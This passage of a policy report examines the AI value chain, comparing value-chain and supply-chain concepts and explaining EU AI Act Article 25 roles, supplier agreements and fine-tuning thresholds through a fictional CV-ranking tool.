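| 6. Fine-tuning | A second developer obtains a model and trains it further | A general chatbot retrained on insurance |
| 7. Integration | A developer combines several systems into one | Exam software that monitors video, audio and typing |

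The typology helps identify who could detect and correct a fault. In the tuition example, the vendor wrote the code but never sees a college's data, while the college has the data but little access to the code. If the software recommends an unfair price, neither can fully explain it alone. API access has a similar problem. Engler and Renda wanted the law to discourage it for high-risk uses because a company could end up selling a system it can't fully observe.

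They acknowledged that some businesses would fall between the types. OpenAI, for example, had begun to let customers fine-tune a model through its API, which combines types 3 and 6. They also left out companies that only collect or prepare data, such as the Kenyan contractor, because no duty in the draft Act fell directly on them.

The CV tool shows another gap in the seven types. The French company fine-tunes a model it cannot download, on the machines of a host that neither developed the model nor uses the tool. Types 2 to 6 each involve two organisations, and none of the seven has a separate role for a marketplace.

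Models are also now used to build other models. In distillation, developers train a smaller "student" model on the answers of a large "teacher" model. The student can then perform nearly as well on some tasks at a much lower cost. Meyers and colleagues think the student probably inherits risks from its teacher. Some developers appear to have distilled competitors' models without permission or payment, which would make those competitors upstream suppliers even though they sold nothing.

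Type 7 fits current products better. Engler and Renda mentioned systems that choose among several other systems to answer a request, much as some products now send each question to the most suitable model. Meyers and colleagues think it is too early to tell what structure the market will have. A few large models could supply everyone else, as in an ordinary vertical chain. Developers could instead keep building on each other's work in a web with no clear top, or each structure could emerge in different parts of the market.

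### Parts that change or join while the product runs

AI products differ from cars, whose makers can list every part and whose parts stay the same until they wear out or someone replaces them. The German information systems researcher Daniel Schnurr (2026) uses three scenarios to show how in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, written for a series from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank. The series received support or input from several CERRE members, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. Microsoft sells both the cloud services and one of the products that Schnurr uses as examples.

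**A system built on another system.** OpenAI develops the GPT models and sells ChatGPT, a system that uses them. Microsoft's Copilot also uses OpenAI's models, so its customers buy the system from a different company than the one that developed the models. Another software firm could make a rival CV tool by adding recruiting features to a general assistant like ChatGPT or Copilot. If the tool's rankings were poor, the cause could be the model, the safety measures and instructions added by the assistant's maker, or the recruiting features. The assistant's maker may have only limited information about the model.

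**Cloud, fine-tuning and live data.** This scenario is close to the position of the French company, which has a contract with the cloud host but may have none with the US model firm. Schnurr adds retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents for each request and gives them to the model with the question. Suppose the CV tool consults an outside database of professional qualifications that is updated daily. The same CV could score 80 on Monday and 65 on Friday because the database's owner reclassified a nursing diploma, even though the model had not changed since the company fine-tuned it. Tests from before the sale would not have revealed the problem.

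An AI agent works through several steps by itself and can use outside tools such as search engines. One agent may also direct others. Schnurr cites an AI financial adviser that combines separate agents for data analysis, trading analysis, carrying out trades and judging risk. When agents interact, they can behave in ways that tests of each model alone would not predict.

Suppose the French company turns its tool into an agent that searches the web for each applicant. For one applicant, the search engine returns an article about a fraudster with the same name, and the applicant's score drops. The search company supplied the input that decided the outcome, but it may not know that the CV tool exists. The two companies were connected for only a few seconds and negotiated no agreement. Article 25 of the AI Act calls for written agreements with suppliers, which Schnurr considers very hard to obtain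 in such cases.

A software bill of materials would not show the article either, because the agent retrieved it during a single search, after the developers built the program. To trace the error, the French company would need a record of what the agent retrieved for each applicant.

Agents also give more influence to the organisation that uses them. Meyers and colleagues point out that this organisation sets the agent's goals, limits and working environment. If the Dutch employer lets the agent search the whole web, the employer increases the chance of mistaken identity, even though the French company wrote the software.

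### Free models and the firms that build on them

Copying a model costs almost nothing, so its developer can spread the cost of training over many customers. If training costs €100 million, that is €100,000 per customer with 1,000 customers and €1,000 with 100,000. A car factory can also spread its fixed costs, but every extra car still needs steel. Because copies cost so little, a developer can give them away, as Meta does with its Llama models and the Chinese firm DeepSeek does with its own. Running a model still costs money, because every answer uses computing power.

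Global value chain theory doesn't easily explain why developers give AI models away. In the theory, lead firms usually outsource work that earns them little, such as sewing, and keep valuable work, such as design. A leading AI model is one of the most expensive things its developer makes. The theory also usually assumes that one firm pays another, but a company can download one of these models without paying or contacting its developer.

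Foster explains the gifts as "strategic market openness", meaning that a developer gives away something valuable because this serves its other aims. Some firms release a small or old model to attract customers to the paid one. Others want their technology to become the standard. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has argued that when companies build on Meta's technology, Meta can more easily add new inventions to its products. Google gained in a similar way from TensorFlow, a free set of tools for building AI that works especially well with Google's own chips. The researchers who built BLOOM, a multilingual model, had academic rather than commercial aims.

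Foster then sorts the relations between AI developers and the firms that use their technology into five types.

| Type | What the downstream firm gets | What keeps it dependent | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Software with AI built in, under a service contract | The supplier keeps most of the AI skills | John Deere's farming technology |
| Captive platform | Access to models and ready-made tools through an API | The supplier controls the models, data and terms | Google's Gemini |
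| Open platform | A choice of models from different developers | The platform controls the computing power | Amazon Bedrock |
| Controlled openness | Weights to download and adapt | Licence conditions and missing training data | Llama |
| Openness | Models and tools under permissive licences | Few formal limits, but the firm needs advanced skills | BLOOM |

The second type helps with a problem in the older theory. Gereffi and colleagues' 2005 typology classes the French company's use of an API as a modular link, even though leaving would be expensive. Foster calls such a link captive, a term the 2005 typology uses for a weak supplier tied to a powerful buyer. In the French company's case, the buyer is the weak party and the supplier is the powerful one.

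The options further down the table give a firm more freedom but require more skill. On a captive platform, the French company can launch a product quickly while others do the difficult engineering. If it used open weights, it would need staff who could run and adapt the model, and they would learn skills the company could use in other products. Foster considers this a real chance for downstream firms to catch up. Research on earlier value chains supports the idea, since some work that lead firms outsourced as unprofitable later became profitable for their suppliers.

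Critics call much of this openness "open washing". Few developers publish their full training data, so a company can adapt a model without being able to build its successor. Licences can also restrict competition. The Llama licence bars firms from using the model's output to train competing models and requires those with more than 700 million monthly users to get further permission.

Foster accepts that leading firms keep much of their power through computing, infrastructure and standards, but argues that even partial openness lowers costs and spreads skills. The two positions are compatible, because a company can get better at using models while still depending on others for new ones. The framework is based on published studies of language models and their licences, and Foster says it still needs testing in actual industries.

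The French company could benefit from a free model even if it never uses one. Its model bill rose from 20 to 25 a year, and switching to a rival's model would have a one-time cost of 15. If the rival also raised its prices, the company could instead run an open model of similar quality for 22 a year (12 for computing power and 10 for an engineer), after the same one-time cost.

At a bill of 25, switching would save 3 a year and take five years to pay for itself, so a manager who plans two years ahead would stay. Above 29.5, switching would save more than 7.5 a year and pay for itself within two years. The open model therefore limits how far the US firm can raise its price before it loses the company as a customer. But if the company did switch, it would still pay a cloud host 12 for computing power.

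## The AI value chain in AI law

The EU AI Act does not define "AI value chain" but uses the term in the title of Article 25, "Responsibilities along the AI value chain", and in Recital 88, which concerns a provider's suppliers. Under Recital 101, providers of general-purpose models have a particular responsibility along the chain because other companies may build many systems on their models. Neither recital specifies where the chain begins or ends.

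The EU AI Act doesn't need to define "value chain" because a company's duties depend on which roles it holds. The Act's definition of a distributor refers to the "supply chain" instead because the drafters took that definition almost unchanged from older EU product safety rules.

### The fixed roles

| Role | Who holds it | Example | Main duty for a high-risk system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name | The French company | Make the system meet the Act's requirements and show that it does |
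| Deployer | Whoever uses a system under its own authority, other than privately | The Dutch employer | Follow the instructions and assign competent people to oversee the system |
| Importer | An EU company that first markets a system bearing a non-EU company's name | A Belgian firm that brings in a Canadian CV tool | Check that the provider has done its assessment and paperwork |
| Distributor | Any other company in the supply chain that makes the system available in the EU | A Dutch reseller of HR software | Check the safety marking and the documents that come with the system |
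| Product manufacturer | The maker of a regulated product that includes a high-risk AI safety component under the maker's name | A lift maker | The provider's duties |
| Model provider | Whoever develops a general-purpose model, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name | The US model firm | Separate duties, whether or not anyone builds a high-risk system on the model |

The provider of a high-risk system has the most duties. The French company must manage the tool's risks, use suitable training data, keep technical documentation, write instructions and design the tool so that people can oversee it. It must then do a conformity assessment to show that the tool meets these requirements. Among the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, education and policing, only biometric systems can currently need an outside assessor, so the French company does the assessment itself.

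The Dutch employer has fewer duties. It must follow the instructions, use relevant and representative input data where it controls that data, keep the tool's logs for at least six months, and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help decide about them.

The EU AI Act covers providers that market AI systems or models in the EU, wherever they are based, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. A US firm that markets its model in the EU therefore also has a role under the Act.

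### Three ways to become the provider

Roles can change after a sale. Under the amended text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

1. It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service.
2. It substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
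3. It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

A staffing agency that resold the CV tool under its own brand would become the provider even if it changed nothing else, although the two companies could allocate the duties differently by contract.

Substantial modification is harder to judge. The Act's definition, quoted on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25* page, covers a change after the sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Schnurr's CERRE paper *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) considers a retailer that uses a vendor's tool to rank outside candidates for entry-level jobs. The retailer starts using it to assess staff for promotion, feeds in attendance records and adds a feature that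 analyses candidates' videos. Schnurr thinks this is probably a substantial modification, because the vendor never assessed the tool for that purpose or tested it on such data.

It is less clear whether smaller changes trigger a new assessment. The retailer might use the tool for every job it advertises, retrain it on the past year's applications, or change the scoring weights in the vendor's own settings. The vendor might replace the underlying model. Much depends on what the first assessment covered, and providers can choose how broad to make it. If the French company assesses its tool for every kind of job, it pays for more testing at the start, but its customers can use the tool more widely without triggering a new assessment. If it assesses the tool only for retail jobs, it saves money, but a customer that uses it for other jobs risks becoming the provider.

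The Dutch employer's hidden cut-off raises the same problem. If the French company's instructions describe the score as an aid to sorting, an employer that hides every CV below 60 is not following them. The employer may also have changed the tool's purpose from sorting applicants to rejecting them, which could make it the provider. But if the French company built a setting that hides low scores, it presumably foresaw that use, and the employer would probably remain a deployer.

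### A chatbot that starts ranking applicants

Suppose that, instead of buying the CV tool, the Dutch employer licenses a chatbot from a German vendor (also fictional) that answers employees' questions about holidays and sick pay. The chatbot is not high-risk. The HR department then gives it a standing instruction to score every CV from 0 to 100 and connects it to the inbox for job applications.

The employer has become the provider of a high-risk system under the third rule, while remaining its deployer, even though nobody has changed the chatbot's code or model. It must now manage risks, test for bias, write documentation and assess the system's conformity. Schnurr reaches the same result for a company that builds a recruiting tool on a general AI system, and stresses that the new purpose triggers the duties, with or without a technical change.

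The vendor stops being the provider of that specific system, though it remains the provider of the chatbot it sells to everyone else. It must also help the employer. The original Act required it to cooperate and to give the necessary information and technical access. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) spelled out what this includes, where relevant:

- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance
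- known limitations and ways in which the system fails
- targeted technical access, including for testing

In this case, the vendor might have to disclose that the chatbot sometimes gives the same CV two different scores and to let the employer run several thousand sample CVs through it.

The amendment also allows authorities to fine companies for breaching these duties, up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, and for the slightly larger "small mid-caps", the limit is the lower figure. A small vendor with a turnover of €40 million would therefore risk a fine of at most €1.2 million, and a large one with a turnover of €2 billion would risk at most €60 million.

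A vendor owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, so every seller of general software has a reason to say this in its terms. The employer would still have all of a provider's duties, but no right under this rule to the documents it needs. It could hardly assess the chatbot properly without them, and the sensible course would be to stop using it to rank people. The French company could not use the exemption for its CV tool, because that tool is high-risk from the start.

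An employer may also become a provider without noticing. Schnurr describes HR staff who rank candidates by hand but ask a general assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates' skills. It is unclear whether that makes the company a provider. A strict reading would turn a great many ordinary users into providers, while a loose one would let an employer in effect rank applicants with a general assistant without anyone having a provider's duties. The Act exempts some systems that perform only a preparatory task, but not those that profile people, which means evaluating them automatically from their personal data. A tool that scores CVs very likely profiles applicants.

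Schnurr doubts that the rule suits AI agents, because an agent connected to a company's files might start comparing applicants during another task, even though nobody chose that purpose for it.

### Written agreements with suppliers

Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and any upstream third party that supplies something used in it to specify, in a written agreement, the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The 2026 amendment added AI models to the list of supplied items, which already covered AI systems, tools, services, components and processes.

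The French company would therefore need agreements with its cloud host and with the Kenyan contractor, because labelling is a service. It would apparently also need one with the US model firm, although it buys access through the host and may have no contract with that firm. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, may publish voluntary template terms for such contracts.

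Suppliers that publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, so the volunteers who maintain the French company's code libraries do not need to sign an agreement. The exemption does not cover general-purpose models, even those anyone can download. A developer that gives its model away may therefore have to reach an agreement with a company it has never heard of, because that company used the model to build a hiring tool.

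The fines for breaking this rule apply to "providers and operators". The labelling contractor is neither, so if it refused to cooperate, the authorities could probably penalise only the French company. The US firm provides a model, and the text does not make clear whether the fines cover model providers.

The article's protection for trade secrets appears to contain a drafting error. It covers the paragraphs on the first provider's help and on product manufacturers, but not the paragraph on supplier agreements, where secrets are most likely to be at stake. Under Recital 88, suppliers should help without compromising their intellectual property or trade secrets, but a recital only guides interpretation.

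The German vendor's ban on high-risk use might not exempt it from the rule on supplier agreements. The ban removes the vendor's duty to help a new provider, but that rule contains no such exception, and the vendor has supplied an AI system that the employer uses as part of a high-risk system.

### Model providers and the one-third rule

Model providers have duties towards the companies that build on their models, whatever those companies build. Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires model providers to give downstream providers enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own obligations. That includes the model's intended tasks, its acceptable uses, its technical requirements, and the type and origin of its training data. Model providers must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Downstream providers may complain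 to the AI Office if a model provider fails to comply.

This information would help the French company less than it might hope. The company would know that the model learned from "public web pages" but not whether those pages linked unbroken employment with merit.

Developers of free and open-source models do not have to provide this documentation unless the model poses "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most powerful models. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual calculations). The developer of an open model outside this category therefore does not have to give downloaders documentation under Article 53, but may need a written agreement under Article 25 with one that builds a high-risk system.

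A company that retrains someone else's model may become a model provider itself. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission proposed treating the company as the provider of a general-purpose model if its further training uses more than one third of the computing power used to train the original.

Suppose the US firm used 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train its model, which has 70 billion weights, also called parameters. The threshold is then 2 × 10²⁴. The French company trains the model on 20,000 labelled CVs of about 1,000 tokens each, a token being a word or part of one, and goes through them three times. That makes 60 million tokens. A common estimate is six operations per parameter per token:

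6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (6 × 10⁷) ≈ 2.5 × 10¹⁹

The French company would have to do nearly 80,000 times as much training to reach the threshold. A company that spent 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations teaching the same model a new set of languages would pass it, since that is about 42 per cent of the computation used to train the original. Its duties would cover only its own changes, so it would document the new training and data but not the US firm's work.

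Downstream companies often do not know how much computing power went into a model. If they cannot find out or estimate it, the guidelines instead use one third of 10²⁵ for models with systemic risk and one third of 10²³ for others. The French company's computing power would still be less than a thousandth of the lower figure.

Computing power is easy to count, but it measures the size of a change to a model better than its effect. Training on the Kenyan labels may have led the model to give lower scores to applicants with gaps in employment, while using a tiny fraction of the threshold amount of computing power. This matters little here, because the French company is already responsible for the whole tool as the provider of a high-risk system. It matters more when someone retrains a model with little computing power to remove its safeguards and publishes the result. The model may be much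 more dangerous, but the person who changed it would not become a model provider under this test.

### Late rules and missing guidance

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Duties of model providers | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk rules for listed uses such as hiring, including Article 25 | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
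| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028, postponed from 2 August 2027 |

The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026 according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, made the two postponements. Its recitals give the reasons as late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one of the standards, on quality management.

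The upper part of the chain has therefore come under enforcement first. The Commission's powers over models began in August (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). By November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). The French company and the Dutch employer have more than a year before their duties as provider and deployer of a high-risk system apply.

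A high-risk system on the market before 2 December 2027 has to meet the new requirements only if its design changes significantly after that date, though public authorities and their suppliers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the French company sells its first copy in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version to private employers without meeting those requirements. Recital 177 of the Act treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification, so it is also unclear whether routine retraining or a model update would end an older system's exemption.

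The guidance that should settle this is late. In *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the European Commission promised separate guidelines during 2026 on responsibilities along the value chain and on substantial modification. MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* reported the plan in December 2025. In June 2026 Schnurr still described the guidelines as forthcoming. Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk appeared on 19 May, after the Commission had missed a February deadline. In late November the Commission was seeking comments on another promised document, a template that certain deployers will use to assess effects on fundamental rights.

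### What the Act's chain leaves out

The Act's chain follows the information a provider needs to make its system comply, so its coverage gradually weakens where suppliers have little such information to give. The cloud host falls within Article 25 because it supplies the French company with a service. The chip designer and the Taiwanese chipmaker supply the host and have no role under the Act, and nothing in the article clearly requires an agreement with them.

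The AI Act addresses energy use only marginally. Model providers must record their model's known or estimated energy consumption and give that record to the AI Office on request, but the Act does not require them to share it with downstream companies. Other provisions encourage voluntary codes and standards that would reduce energy use. The Act sets no limit on the electricity or water that a model or data centre may consume.

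The Act's data rules expressly cover labelling, so the French company must examine how the contractor labelled the CVs and whether the labels introduced bias. If the contractor's staff worked 12-hour shifts for very low pay, this would matter under the Act only to the extent that tiredness made their labelling worse. The Act treats the contractor as a source of data and information. Its workers' conditions are left to labour law and to due diligence law, which applies only to very large companies.

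Attard-Frost and Widder's broader definition, based on all the resources that go into AI systems, would include all three. But a product safety law is mainly meant to ensure that products are safe to sell, so it would be an awkward tool for regulating mines or wages in another country.

### Other names for the chain

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses both terms. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework deals with third-party software and data under "supply chain issues". The framework's 2024 companion, a profile for generative AI, lists 12 risks, including "value chain and component integration". This is the risk that an organisation builds on data, models or software that it cannot trace or has not properly vetted. The profile describes the chain from the position of one organisation looking upstream, much as a supply chain manager would. The French company would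 check the US model and the Kenyan labels, and the Dutch employer would check the French tool. The profile lists energy use as a separate risk. It is voluntary, so it does not change anyone's legal role.

The OECD's due diligence guidance for responsible AI, published in 2026, covers more of the AI value chain than the other instruments compared here. It addresses companies that supply inputs such as data, computing power and finance, companies that develop and run AI systems, and companies in other industries that use them. It applies the OECD's general method, under which a company looks for harm connected with its business, acts to prevent it, tracks the results and helps to put right any harm it caused or contributed to. The OECD's standards for multinational companies cover labour and the environment, including the Kenyan labellers' pay and the data centre's electricity. The guidance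 is not binding, which makes its broad scope easier for governments to accept.

American state laws mostly regulate two roles, developer and deployer, rather than the whole AI value chain. Colorado passed the first broad law of this kind in 2024, requiring both to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems. Anyone who intentionally and substantially modified a system counted as a developer, a rule close to Article 25 of the EU AI Act. Legislators postponed the law from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one on automated decisions, which takes effect in January 2027. The new law requires developers to give deployers documentation, and deployers to tell people about the technology and explain decisions that go against them.

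A Texas law in force since January 2026 forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Unequal results alone do not prove intent, so the law would offer little help to a Texan applicant whom the CV tool marked down for a gap in employment. The Illinois rule, also in force since January 2026, applies only to employers. They may not use AI in hiring if it has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, and they must tell applicants that they use it. An employer in Illinois could therefore be liable for a bias that began with labels in Kenya, while the rule would not reach the company that commissioned the labels.

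British policy documents generally use "supply chain" and "life cycle" rather than "value chain". In its 2023 white paper on AI regulation, the government acknowledged that it was not yet clear how to divide responsibility among the companies in the chain, and chose not to intervene at that stage. It left existing regulators to apply general principles, such as fairness and accountability, within their own fields.

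The UK government's 2025 code of practice on the cyber security of AI has a principle on securing the supply chain and lists five groups: developers, system operators, data custodians, end-users and "affected entities". The last group includes people affected by an AI system's decisions even if they never use it, such as applicants rejected after an AI tool ranks them. But the code is voluntary and concerns security, so it does not address unfair rankings by a tool that is secure.

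## Where the four concepts overlap and where they differ

Most of the parties behind the CV tool belong to several of the four chains. The chains differ in what people trace through those parties, what they measure and where they stop tracing.

| | Generic value chain | Supply chain | Global value chain | AI value chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unit of analysis** | One firm, here the French company | Linked organisations, here all seven parties | Stages in at least two countries, such as labelling in Kenya and development in France | The actors and activities behind an AI system, here the CV tool |
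| **What flows** | Work and costs, from one activity to the next | Products, services, information and money | Inputs, the value each stage adds, and lead firms' instructions | Models, data and components, plus the information a provider needs to comply |
| **Which way** | Towards the buyer, with revenue coming back | Both ways | Products go downstream, and instructions go either way, depending on who leads | Components and documents mostly go downstream, and fault reports go up |
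| **Where it ends** | After-sales service to the Dutch employer | The final customer, the Dutch employer | End use, or disposal in broader definitions | Undefined, though the AI Act's duties stop at the Dutch employer |
| **What people measure** | Margin: 8 on revenue of 100 | Lead time, stock, cost and continuity: about a week of downtime a year | Value added: at most 4 of the 100 in Kenya | No agreed measure; the AI Act requires an assessment that the tool complies |
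| **Question** | Which activities earn the firm money? | Will the inputs arrive? | Who sets the terms, and who keeps the value? | Who must do what? |

The chains also include different numbers of the seven parties. Porter's chain covers only the French company and treats the others as its suppliers and buyers. The supply chain includes all seven. The global value chain includes six, or seven if the Dutch employer's use of the tool counts as a stage. The AI Act reaches five, three through their roles and two as suppliers, and leaves out the chip designer and the chipmaker.

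None of the chains includes the job applicants, except as suppliers of CVs or, under the AI Act, as people the employer must notify.

### One cloud contract, four readings

The French company pays its cloud host 20 a year to run the US firm's model. Suppose the host runs the model in Ireland, keeps 12 and passes 8 to the US firm.

- **Generic value chain:** the contract is a cost, half of the 40 that the French company spends on operations.
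- **Supply chain:** it is a link between two suppliers, and the tool stops working if the link breaks.
- **Global value chain:** it is a stage that takes place abroad, adding up to 12 of value in Ireland and up to 8 in the United States. Ordinary trade figures would show 20 coming from Ireland and nothing from the US.
- **AI value chain:** it is the supply of a service for a high-risk system, so Article 25 requires a written agreement.

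Suppose one clause lets the host replace the model with a newer version at 30 days' notice. If the host does this twice a year and the French company spends 2 on retesting each time, the company's margin falls from 8 to 4. A supply chain manager would want to know whether another host still offers the old version. An analyst of global value chains would see the clause as evidence of the host's power, because the French company would probably not have agreed to it if it could easily leave the host. A lawyer would check whether the host has to explain what changed, and whether the new version substantially modifies the tool.

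These readers could reach opposite conclusions about the same contract, because a cheap, reliable host might still refuse to supply the documents the French company needs to assess its tool.

### Goods logic and service logic

Attard-Frost and Widder draw a sharper distinction. In *The Ethics of AI Value Chains*, they criticize regulators and researchers for using "supply chain" and "value chain" interchangeably when the two are different kinds of structure. Drawing on the marketing scholars Stephen Vargo and Robert Lusch, they argue that supply chains follow a "goods-dominant logic", in which tangible products move one way, from producers to a consumer who uses them up, while value chains follow a "service-dominant logic", in which relationships, exchange and intangible resources matter most.

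Under the goods logic, a map of the CV tool would follow data from the people who wrote the training text, through the US firm and the French company, to the recruiters. Under the service logic, it would also include the money and knowledge that flow upstream, the electricity and water that the cloud host uses, and the minerals in its chips.

The theory also changes the meaning of "value". For Attard-Frost and Widder, several parties create value together and each judges it differently. No single price measures all the effects of the ranked list, which saves the Dutch recruiters time, brings the French company revenue and may keep an applicant from getting an interview.

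The standard definitions of a supply chain, such as the one by Mentzer and colleagues, include flows both upstream and downstream, which conflicts with the claim that supply chains run one way. Among the older definitions they reviewed, Martin Christopher's from 1992 already described a network of organisations whose activities "produce value" for the final consumer. A review by Giunipero and colleagues, cited on Virginia Tech's page on supply chain management, found a consensus on what a supply chain is but no agreed definition of supply chain management.

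Including minerals or investments in the analysis doesn't separate the concepts either. Valdivia traced AI's supply chain back to the mines, and Cen and colleagues included investments in their map of the AI supply chain. Attard-Frost and Widder criticize research on "AI", "algorithmic" and "data" supply chains, which they say concentrates on data moving downstream. That may be a fair criticism of those studies, but it shows only that the researchers chose a narrow scope.

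A web-like shape is not unique to value chains either. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Evolving From Value Chain to Value Grid* treats the value chain as the traditional, linear view and recommends thinking of value creation as multidirectional instead. Attard-Frost and Widder partly agree, describing value chains as fairly linear structures inside larger nonlinear networks. Value chains and supply chains also share some history, since supply chain management draws on the value chain concept, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Supply-Chain Management Effect*.

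Attard-Frost and Widder cite a 2006 paper by Andrew Feller, Dan Shunk and Tom Callarman, *Value Chains Versus Supply Chains*, for the claim that the two chains have different properties. But that paper supports a milder distinction. Feller, Shunk and Callarman argue that both chains run through the same network of companies, with products and services flowing towards the customer and value flowing back as demand and cash. Supply chain managers concentrate on suppliers and efficiency, while value chain managers concentrate on what customers want. In the CV case, the ranked list goes to the Dutch employer, and the employer's payment and request for faster rankings come back.

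The Institute for Manufacturing also separates the terms by purpose, recommending the supply chain view for questions about resilience and trade exposure and the value chain view for questions about where value arises and who keeps it. Policymakers who confuse the two may miss chances to help industries move into more valuable work, because efficient logistics don't guarantee a larger share of the value.

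If the French government pays for a second cloud host in France, the CV tool can survive an outage in Ireland, and the 12 for computing stays in France when the French host runs the tool. But both hosts run the US firm's model, so the 8 still goes to the United States. To keep that 8, the government would have to support a French model instead.

Distinguishing supply chains from value chains by purpose is less open to the objections than distinguishing them by goods and services. It doesn't require supply chains to run in one direction or value chains to be webs.

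### Casanovas's table

Casanovas accepts the contrast between goods and services. He compares four chains in a table, including one for the Delta model. Its entries for the other three are, in summary:

| | Supply chain | Global value chain | AI value chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Definition** | Creating value in the network that sources and supplies products | Activities that bring a product to market on a global scale | A framework for turning data into intelligence and added value, including social, ethical and legal value |
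| **Object** | The physical flow of materials and products | All activities from design to global distribution | The life cycle from acquiring data to the user's access |
| **Aims** | Better logistics and stock control, lower costs | Trade, management of production networks, fair benefits for every country involved | Reducing bias and other risks, legal compliance, managing shared responsibility, protecting intellectual property |

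Some of the entries are inaccurate. If supply chains contained only physical flows, the CV tool's supply chain would include only the chips that pass from Taiwan to the cloud host. It would leave out the model, the labels and the software updates, which are the inputs most likely to affect an applicant's score. Casanovas's own article cites work on the supply chain of large language models, where most of what firms supply is not physical.

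Casanovas's definition of the global value chain depends on where a product is sold, while the World Bank's depends on where its stages take place. A French cheese made entirely from French inputs and sold in 50 countries would fit Casanovas's wording but not the World Bank's. A CV tool sold only in France would fit the World Bank's definition if Kenyan workers labelled its data, but it would hardly fit Casanovas's, which refers to the market "on a global scale".

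Some people want global value chains to benefit every country fairly, but many chains do not. The jeans factories of Torreón, for example, gained work and then lost almost half their jobs. Casanovas's table lists the normative goal of fair benefits in the same row as the ordinary aims of a stock manager. This entry likely comes from a 2015 publication by the UN Industrial Development Organization, which Casanovas and Noriega discuss. The publication combines a descriptive approach, which shows how chains work, with a normative one, which sets out what should change.

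The row therefore mixes the aims of different people, and some of these aims conflict. The table lists both legal compliance and the protection of intellectual property as aims of the AI value chain, but Article 25 may require a supplier to reveal information that it would rather keep as a trade secret. The table does not indicate which aim should take priority.

Casanovas finds that the AI Act and its preparatory documents refer to a supply chain, a global chain, a chain of economic value, a chain of obligations and a chain of compliance. The texts treat these as equivalent without defining them or explaining how they relate. The only chain he finds defined is a "data value chain", in a glossary, and he finds no explanation there of how to measure it.

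The criticism is fair for the AI Act but not for EU law as a whole, because the Chips Act defines its supply chain and value chain separately and gives them different legal effects.

Research by the legal scholar Anna Beckers, cited by Casanovas and Noriega, helps to explain why EU law has no common concept. Company law focuses on a lead company that is responsible for its chain. Consumer law lists several companies that share responsibility, in an order of priority. Trade law and the rules on market practices focus on products and how firms trade them. A single definition would have to serve all three areas of law, which have different purposes.

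### A separate ethical and legal chain

Casanovas's remedy is an ethical and legal AI value chain, separate from the economic one but coordinated with it, which he develops for European finance. Whereas Porter treats legal work as a support activity, Casanovas makes compliance a primary activity linked to all the others. He reasons that a company that breaks the law may be unable to sell its system or use its data at all, and may expose its partners to liability.

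He builds the chain in five steps:

1. Match each of Porter's activities with the legal and ethical duties that apply to it.
2. Treat compliance as a primary activity.
3. Coordinate liability, transparency and explainability, with accountability connecting them. Accountability here means that a company can prove it complied.
4. Design human intervention into every stage, in proportion to the risk.
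5. Combine the Delta model's three strategies within EU rules, with shared standards in place of lock-in.

The first step produces a grid of nine activities and four kinds of duty, or 36 cells. Two of its rows look like this, with the CV tool as the example:

| Activity | Liability | Transparency | Accountability | Explainability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Inbound logistics** | A legal basis for using the CVs | Records of where the data came from | Rules for managing the data | Knowing the quality and history of the data |
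| **Service** | Liability for defects and harm | Disclosure after an incident | A register of challenges | Meaningful human review |

In the service row, Porter's scheme lists the French company's work for the employer that pays: installing the tool, training recruiters and making repairs. Casanovas's version also covers the applicant, by adding a register of challenges and a human who reviews disputed decisions. An empty cell in his version would reveal a missing safeguard even if the company was profitable and always delivered on time.

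The grid could also help companies that face several laws at once. A bank that uses AI may have to follow the AI Act, data protection law, rules on digital resilience and rules on consumer credit. Each law divides the work differently, and a shared list of activities would let the bank see all the rules that apply to a given activity.

Casanovas goes further for "embedded finance", where people get a loan or insurance through a shop or another non-financial platform. Customers may not know which regulated company is behind the offer. He wants that company to stay visible and customers to be able to challenge a decision without first working out who caused it. A similar right would help an applicant who can't tell whether the labels or the employer's cut-off led to her rejection.

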